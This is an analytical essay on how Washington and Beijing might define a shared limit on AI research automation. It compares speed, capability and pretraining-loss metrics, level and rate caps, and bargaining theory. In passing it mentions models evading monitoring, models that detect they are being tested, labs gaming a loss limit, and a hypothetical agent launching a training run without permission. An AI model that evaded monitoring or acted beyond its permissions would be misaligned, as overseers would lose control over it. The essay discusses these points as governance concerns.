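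## Would measuring speed or capability treat the two countries more equally?

Lab A and Lab B could change their task shares by reorganising, and their capital shares by paying for chips differently, but neither step would improve their next models. A threshold based on results would avoid these problems because it does not depend on who employs whom, what they earn or which tasks count as research. It could apply to capability (how good a laboratory's best model is) or to speed (how fast its models improve).

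Measuring results can also detect progress that measuring inputs would miss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations per model, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, already includes a speed threshold, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI plausibly explains the difference. This is the closest thing in use to a speed limit that two governments could share, and an outside organisation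 has tried to measure the quantity it depends on.

### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

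The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them, which put them on the same timeline as public ones.

Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than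 its competitors'.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and gradable answers. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. How far the result applies to open-ended work is unknown.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If AI's share were half, which is more than Tadepalli allows, the pace would have risen to about 1.45 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share either.

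Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

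Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

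All of them were judging Anthropic within about three months, and the company had no foreign inspectors to mislead. Two rival governments could hardly attach a penalty to a threshold of two if competent analysts can estimate 1.4 or 1.9 for the same laboratory.

Comparing each laboratory with its own past adds an inequality, because a laboratory that used to be slower can cross the threshold more easily. Suppose Lab A used to gain 1 point a month on a capability scale and Lab B 0.8, and both now gain 1.6. Lab B has doubled its pace and crosses the threshold, but Lab A doesn't because its pace is only 1.6 times what it was. Chip shortages may have slowed Chinese laboratories in the past, which would give them a low baseline. Brinsa mentions a similar problem at Anthropic, where a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

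The opposite bias comes from computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. With compute for experiments held constant, it estimates that

pace = (2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3,

where *L* is how many times faster AI makes the staff at everything they do, and a pace of 1 is the rate without AI. An *L* of 4 gives a pace of about 1.75, and it takes an *L* of about 5.3 to double the pace. But if export controls stopped Lab B's training runs from growing, the final 1/3 would disappear and Lab B would need an *L* of about 7.4. A laboratory short of chips could therefore automate considerably more than its rival before crossing the same threshold.

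(Cotra's estimate of *L* at Anthropic is about 10, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.)

Speed measurements also lag behind changes in pace. If a laboratory doubled its pace overnight, its average pace over the previous year would be 1.25 times the old rate after three months and 1.5 times after six. A shorter averaging period would show the change sooner, but it would cover fewer models, so the estimate would be noisier.

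### Why a follower is harder to judge

A laboratory can speed up without automating anything. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a method speeds up the laboratory that invents it and every laboratory that copies it.

A follower has more to copy than a leader does. Suppose Lab A's best model scores 100 on an invented scale and Lab B's scores 92. Both laboratories gain 1 point a month, so Lab A has an eight-month lead. Lab B gets 0.6 of its monthly point from its own research. The rest comes from reproducing published methods and from distilling Lab A's models, which together close 5% of the gap each month:

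Lab B's monthly gain = 0.6 + 0.05 × gap.

Now Lab A automates much of its research and doubles its pace to 2 points a month, while Lab B changes nothing. The gap widens, so Lab B has more to copy. After a year the gap is about 17 points and Lab B is gaining almost 1.5 points a month. Eventually the gap settles at 28 points, with Lab B also gaining 2 points a month. Lab B would then break a rule against doubling its pace, even though its AI does no more of the research than before.

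Measuring speed can also understate the effect of AI. If American companies blocked half of the copying, Lab B's pace would fall from 1 point a month to 0.8. Lab B could then use AI to raise the output of its own research by a third, which would bring its pace back to 1, so a speed measurement would show no change.

To separate copying from automation, an inspector would have to know where Lab B's ideas and training data came from. Lab B has good reason to hide any distillation, and Lab A can see only part of it. METR had access to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic did not rely comparably on a leader's models, but METR still found it hard to determine how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. The same check at a Chinese laboratory would be less reliable, and the inspector could accuse the laboratory of automation that it had not carried out.

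American laboratories also learn from published Chinese methods, so the problem affects both countries. It is probably larger for China as long as Chinese models are behind.

Measuring capability doesn't require knowing what caused it. If both governments care only about how powerful a model is, it doesn't matter whether the laboratory built it using human researchers, agents or answers from a competitor's model. But capability is only one possible consequence of AI research automation, so this approach doesn't measure the automation itself.

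### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

The most developed proposal for a shared capability limit came from OpenAI in November 2026. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a test text of *N* tokens is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*,

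where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity, the other common name for the measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it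 reached about 0.76.

Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's provides for outside checks.

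One advantage of loss is that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Another is that it is available before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, begins.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

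The main one is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from the reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

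Kaplan also thinks that laboratories could evade a limit with almost no downside. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that a laboratory could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If a limit restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

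Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the finished model's capability would fix the problem in the table, but the scores there come from Anthropic's index, and Beijing would have little reason to accept an American company's index. Measuring how much AI speeds up research would bring back the difficulties METR had.

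### Which country would a loss limit favour?

Laboratories currently test their models on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the loss values. A limit shared by the United States and China would need a common test, and the choice of text for that test would affect which country reached the limit first.

A good score is a disadvantage under such a limit. Suppose Lab A's model has a loss of 0.80 on English text and 0.90 on Chinese, while Lab B's has 0.88 on English and 0.82 on Chinese. If the limit is 0.85, Lab A crosses it on an English test and Lab B crosses it on a Chinese one. If the test weights both languages equally, each model scores exactly 0.85. The negotiators would also have to measure loss per character or per byte instead of per token, because different models divide the same text into different tokens.

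Computer code is less tied to a national language, but comments and names in American code are mostly in English. A company's models may also be unusually good at predicting its own programming style. Using OpenAI's sample would require either OpenAI to show its code to a Chinese laboratory or the laboratory to hand over its model. A public sample would avoid that, but laboratories could leave similar text out of pretraining and teach the missing skills later. Newly written text from both countries would be harder to prepare for.

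American laboratories would probably reach a common limit first, since their best models are ahead and they have far more compute for large training runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this on its private sample, which has no public scores for Chinese models.

The limit's effect after pretraining is less clear. Chinese laboratories rarely use domestic chips for the main training of large models but often use them to run finished ones, and reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks. Much distillation also takes place after pretraining. A loss limit would therefore still allow some of the methods that suit Chinese laboratories best. But a laboratory with ten times the compute can also do far more reinforcement learning. After reaching the limit, Lab A could move its chips from pretraining larger models to reinforcement learning, and its lead in finished models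 might even grow. No published figures show which country relies more on later training, so the American disadvantage at the limit itself may not last.

### Level caps and rate caps

Pachocki's limits are level caps, which restrict how capable a model may become, whereas a rate cap restricts how fast models may improve. A general call to slow down, such as the one Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei made in September, is closer to a rate cap.

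The difference matters a lot when one side is ahead. In the earlier example, Lab A scores 100, Lab B scores 92, and each gains 1 point a month. The table compares their positions eight months later.

| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 108 | 100 | 8 points, or 8 months |
| Level cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Rate cap of 0.5 points a month | 104 | 96 | 8 points, or 16 months |

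A level cap at Lab A's present score stops Lab A immediately and lets Lab B catch up in eight months at its current pace. Halving both labs' pace keeps the gap at 8 points but doubles the time Lab B needs to cover it.

Now that American models are ahead, a level cap favours China and a rate cap favours the United States. The hypothetical lead in the example is plausible because it is close to the nine months by which Ahmed says Chinese models may fall behind.

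Lab B might need longer than eight months to catch up under a level cap, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. With the 5% assumption, it would take about ten months. If Lab A blocked copying entirely, it would take more than thirteen. Export controls could slow Lab B further, so Washington could formally accept a level cap and use chip policy to delay parity. Even at parity, Lab A would have ten times the compute and could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

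It would also be hard to agree on Lab A's "present level". 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and that the November one scores well above the company's best released model. If negotiators set the cap at the level of the best public model, Anthropic would already be over it. If they used the best private model instead, China would be agreeing to a number it couldn't verify, and would learn how far ahead its competitor was. Private models also affect estimates of speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

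OpenAI's version sets a series of limits, each lifted once monitoring is good enough. If Lab A had to wait three months at each limit, three waits would give Lab B enough time to catch up at its current pace, provided no limit stopped Lab B on the way. If each laboratory had to meet the monitoring milestone separately, Lab A might pass a limit quickly because it had invested more in monitoring, while Lab B could reach the limit later and get stuck. A milestone that lifted the limit for everyone would remove that obstacle but would let a laboratory with poor monitoring proceed.

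Lorica reports that Anthropic sees another problem with waiting, because laboratories could use the time to find better ways to train models. When the limit lifted, the laboratory with more compute for experiments would probably have more improvements ready to use. Lab A could soon regain some of the lead it lost during the pause.

The effect of a rate cap also depends on how it is designed. Suppose Lab A in the United States gains 2 points a month and Lab B in China gains 1. A common cap of 1 point a month would slow only Lab A and stop the gap from growing. If each laboratory instead had to halve its pace, Lab A would gain 1 point a month and Lab B 0.5, so the gap would keep growing, though half as fast. In this case, China would prefer the common cap and the United States the proportional one.

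These preferences would reverse if a Chinese laboratory took the lead. With Lab B at 100 and Lab A at 92, a level cap at 100 would stop Lab B and allow Lab A to catch up, while a common rate cap of 0.5 points a month would turn an eight-month Chinese lead into a sixteen-month one. If American negotiators had secured a rate cap to protect their lead, the United States would still be bound by it after falling behind.

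## What have Washington and Beijing said that bears on a definition?

Neither government has publicly asked for a level cap, a rate cap or any other limit on AI research automation. But Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and officials' later accounts of those meetings show which terms the two sides share.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the plan after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Washington had still made no formal announcement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

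The two governments made the plan official during Xi's visit to Washington in late September, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. However, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026".

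The difference in names could cause trouble in a negotiation. Trump dislikes the word "AI" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement, so the White House's term covers ordinary AI too. A limit on superintelligence would cover every chatbot under the White House's definition, but perhaps no existing system under the one researchers use. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese text still says "AI".

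Neither passage defines an incident. A communication channel suits sudden events, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers. But research automation builds up over months, and the share of a laboratory's research tasks done by AI could rise from 40% to 80% without an event that either government would call an incident.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and reports only one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. It does not mention a November round of the AI dialogue.

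The American account contains more. On 20 November Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The same day, Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a specific definition.

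| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | Agreed, under the name "SI" | Agreed, under the name "AI" |
| Using the term "super intelligence" (September) | Agreed | Official text says "AI" |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's description | Not in the record |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions (November) | Bessent's description | Not in the record |
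| AI always under human control (November) | Military decisions only | Xi's own position |

The omissions don't prove that Trump and Bessent were wrong, because the Chinese record is short. But a Chinese negotiator could deny having agreed to any guardrails without contradicting anything Beijing has published.

None of these statements includes a metric. The closest is the computing-power threshold in the American chip rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but the United States imposed it on China, and it does not measure how much research AI does.

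Human control is the only idea that recurs in both governments' statements. Xi had already raised it in Washington in September, and in 2024 he agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Human control depends on who makes decisions, which most of the candidate metrics don't measure. Lab A's labour ratio could rise from 6 to 60 while people still approved every important step, and Xi's condition would arguably still hold. Lab B could violate the condition with a ratio of 4 if its agents launched one large training run without permission. Fully automated research would violate it under almost any interpretation.

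### What China objects to

Beijing's longest-standing principle in this area is a right to develop. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, evidently referring to American chip controls.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that controls on advanced chips were still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting. A Fudan University analysis of the May summit begins with these controls because AI development depends on advanced chips. This priority matters for a definition because a government trying to get more chips may see a cap on compute as another chip control presented as a safety measure.

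Some Chinese commentators already distrust American motives. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai. They also expected more American curbs, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. These views may not be the government's, but they have some basis in the arithmetic, since a 15% cap on the agent compute share, for example, would leave Lab A's tenfold advantage in agents intact.

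In September both governments said they wanted a fair and reciprocal relationship. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) gives the formula as "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and the title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China". In a negotiation, Washington could use this language to defend the 15% cap because both countries would follow the same rule, and Beijing could use it to oppose the cap because the rule would preserve an advantage that export controls helped to create.

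The two governments may also want different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat earlier AI discussions partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like past climate talks, while the United States put its National Security Council and State Department in charge and concentrated on managing risks. If that is still true, Beijing could be satisfied with a dialogue that continues for years without producing a number.

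### The *Qiushi* article

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the strongest Chinese statement about runaway AI three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

Readers disagree about how significant the article is. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says it contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious reading is that it gives the journal's own view and doesn't mark a change of policy. The article also doesn't call for a slowdown.

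Even the key term is uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as an "intelligence burst". An explosion in I. J. Good's sense comes from AI improving AI, so a government that feared one would want to measure research automation. But a burst could mean any period of very fast progress, including one that came from more chips or a new training method, so a government that feared one might prefer to measure the speed of progress.

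The article is better evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss the danger openly than that Beijing would accept a limit. That openness still has some value. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), says it matters a lot to have a "green light from the top in China" before talks begin.

Chinese companies appear less worried than the journal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A self-training model wouldn't necessarily mean fully automated research, because people could still choose its goals and approve each run. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence.

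Chinese officials could also argue for ignoring the question. The scholar Di Dongsheng believes that America's "AI bubble" will burst, and the English introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* says that China's leadership has so far preferred practical uses of AI to the pursuit of superintelligence. An official who shared those views would see little reason to open Chinese laboratories to inspectors in exchange for American restraint, because the official would expect the American effort to fail anyway.

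### Washington's resistance to rules

The Trump administration has opposed regulation more consistently than it has described any danger from AI. The Irish Times (2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to hamper states' efforts to regulate AI companies, after publishing a plan to speed up American innovation. He has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI.

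He spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day. The two positions are compatible, because an agreement between two countries is not a global rule. But the difference might matter little within the United States, because to enforce any shared threshold, Washington would have to regulate American companies by collecting figures from them and being ready to restrain them.

American specialists on China also doubt that the two sides are ready to negotiate limits. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said. He mentioned the two sides' different perceptions of risk and the lack of data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

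Kyle Chan would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents and leave detailed disclosure requirements for later. Sheehan hopes for something "short of cooperation", such as technical exchanges on how to test models that detect they are being tested. Both approaches could start without a metric and would postpone one, because every candidate metric in the earlier sections requires a laboratory to disclose information about its staff, chips, work or models.

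### Amodei's call to slow down

The most prominent American proposal for restraint came from a company, Anthropic. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the improvement of the best models. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, discusses the response in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

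Martin says the proposal was for a slower pace instead of a pause because many people in the industry believe that someone will eventually build any technology that is possible, so an indefinite pause seems impractical to them. A slower pace might give people enough time to put guardrails in place. But Martin also describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without assurance that its competitors won't take advantage. Money makes slowing down harder too. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay appeared, and AI stocks fell that week.

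Countries face the same dilemma, and Amodei had taken a hard line on China well before September. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, in which he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Semafor reports that he also argued there that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and that chip export controls would help. In May Anthropic described computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier AI and urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

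It is hard to slow down and stay ahead unless China slows down too. In the earlier example of an 8-point lead, Lab B would catch up in 16 months if only Lab A halved its pace, but Lab A would keep its lead if both did. An agreement could slow both labs equally, but so could export controls that slowed Lab B while Lab A slowed voluntarily. Chinese readers who know Amodei's views on chips have reason to suspect that he would accept export controls in place of an agreement.

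Amodei doesn't speak for the American government. He wants more regulation than the White House does, and has clashed over it with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He also wants tighter chip controls, and has compared the administration's plans to sell advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia would benefit from looser controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's delegation in May during an impasse over sales of the company's H200 chip to China. A shared limit on research compute might suit Amodei, but it would reduce demand for Nvidia's products in both countries unless it came with permission to sell more in China.

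### What each government would probably resist

Neither government has commented on any of the candidate metrics, so the objections below are inferences from their general positions and from the worked examples.

China would probably resist any metric that required a complete inventory of its chips. An inventory could expose smuggled hardware and show Washington where the next export control would hurt most. Beijing might offer an inventory in return for looser controls, but the United States has been tightening them.

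Beijing would also have reason to reject limits that preserve the present gap, such as a proportional rate cap or a cap on the agent compute share. A level cap near the current frontier would suit it better while its models are behind. This assumes that Chinese leaders care about who is ahead. If they mainly want AI to spread through the economy, they might accept a limit on frontier research that didn't restrict ordinary uses, even if it preserved the American lead.

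Any index that an American company designed would also be hard to square with "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

The United States would probably resist a level cap for the same reason China might like it, and it would resist a cap on all research compute more strongly than a cap on agents.

Washington would probably also distrust any metric that relied on figures from Chinese laboratories without inspection, especially the capital share, which state subsidies can distort. But inspection would have to be mutual, and American companies have unreleased models to protect. The administration would have to choose between accepting unverified Chinese figures and allowing Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. Given its dislike of regulation, it may prefer to have no metric and keep relying on chip controls.

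Divisions within each country could change these positions. The White House might accept a rate cap if it listened to Amodei and China accepted the cap too, but it might refuse any cap if it listened to Sacks. In China, officials who took the *Qiushi* warning seriously might favour a limit on fully automated research, but Zhipu would have reason to lobby against the limit if the definition covered a self-training model.

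## How do unequal starting positions affect the chances of agreement?

Both governments could want a limit on AI research automation and still fail to agree on one, because limits based on most candidate metrics would burden one of them more than the other. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much such inequality matters. Rival countries have accepted unequal terms before, in agreements on battleships, nuclear missiles and greenhouse gases.

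### When the rival gains more

Realists are pessimistic about agreement because no world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own security. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they mainly want to stop others from getting ahead of them. Such a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its partner more. Kenneth Waltz, whom Grieco quotes, explained that if two states split a gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use the extra to damage or destroy the other.

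Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula that Grieco used for this. In simpler notation,

utility = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain),

where *k* is above zero and measures how much a state minds the gap. Suppose a level cap would be worth 4 units to the United States and 10 to China, compared with their positions today, and a rate cap would be worth the reverse. Both caps make AI safer for everyone, but each also helps one side in the race. If *k* is 1 for both governments, the United States values the level cap at 4 − 6 = −2, and China values the rate cap at −2. Each vetoes one of the caps, although either cap would leave both countries better off than today. A compromise worth 7 to each would pass whatever the value of *k*.

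Lieshout objects first that the formula is milder than Grieco's words. According to Grieco, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should refuse, but with a *k* of 0.7 its utility is 0.5, so it should accept. The more important objection is that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state will join an alliance that benefits its partner far more than itself if the alternative is its own destruction. If the United States expected an unrestrained race to cost both countries 5 units, having no deal would be worth −5 to it, and it would accept the level cap at −2. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is.

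The side that gains more can also compensate the other. Grieco mentions that Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join the European Monetary System, and that Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would have supported Norwegian industry. In a deal on AI, chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer, since Beijing wants them and Washington controls them. But they would also increase the research capacity that Washington wants to limit, giving China a new relative gain.

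### When a lead can be used

Grieco treats sensitivity to the gap as inherent to states. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that it comes from a state's circumstances. In Powell's model, two states can cooperate economically but can also fight. If a state would lose little by fighting, it can use a lead in gains to conquer the other, and cooperation breaks down. If fighting would do great damage to both, the lead has little military use, and they can cooperate even when one gains more. On this account, *k* itself needs explaining, as the political science blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) says of relative-gains concerns in general.

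Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains block a deal only if two conditions hold: the states can't credibly promise not to use a lead to extract more later, and they can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. The American and Chinese governments could try to avoid the second condition by changing any terms that would shift the balance, but they would first have to agree on what the present balance is. If a rate cap halved both laboratories' pace, an American negotiator could say that it preserved the balance because Lab A's lead in points would stay the same, while a Chinese negotiator could say that it doubled the gap because Lab B would need twice as long to close it.

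People disagree about whether a country could use a lead in AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In his chapter, James Fearon rejects the fear that superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence. He doubts that AI will ever make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker can't rehearse it and the defender can add decoys, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a country far behind in AI could still deter an invasion.

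If Fearon is right, *k* should be fairly low and an unequal threshold fairly tolerable. However, a lead that doesn't make invasion possible might still help with espionage, cyberattacks or trade disputes, and extracting concessions is enough to satisfy Fearon's first condition. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Two governments that believed in a decisive AI weapon would bargain as if one existed.

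Retaliation, the usual remedy for broken promises, may not work here. In the blog essay's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 3 over three rounds if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat, so both have reason to cooperate as long as there is a next round. But if cheating once lets a player eliminate the other, there may be no next round in which to retaliate. A government that thinks fully automated research could lead to a permanent advantage will therefore care less about penalties for violations than about being able to respond in time.

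### Why lasting terms are harder to settle

Even if neither government feared the other's gains, they would still have to choose among deals that both prefer to no deal. Fearon thinks earlier theorists neglected this problem because they focused on enforcement.

In his model, two states can share a benefit worth 1 unit a year, but only under one of two deals. State 1 gets a share *x* under the deal it prefers and a smaller share *y* under the other, and State 2 gets the remainder. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede. Meanwhile they pay yearly costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the lack of an agreement. Unless one side concedes at once, the expected wait is

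(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *r* is the yearly rate at which both states discount the future. The table takes each state's cost of waiting as 0.5 a year.

| Choice between | Discount rate of 10% | Discount rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 1.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 6.7 years | 33 years |

The numbers are illustrative. States that care more about the future hold out longer, because the years they would spend under bad terms matter more to them. A greater danger shortens the wait. If both governments thought that going without a deal did them 2 units of harm a year instead of 0.5, the wait would fall from 6.7 years to 1.9. Experts also disagree about the size of that harm. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that racing is dangerous because it makes companies cut corners, while Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more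 transparent race could be safer than a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. A government persuaded by Kreps would probably be in less of a hurry to settle.

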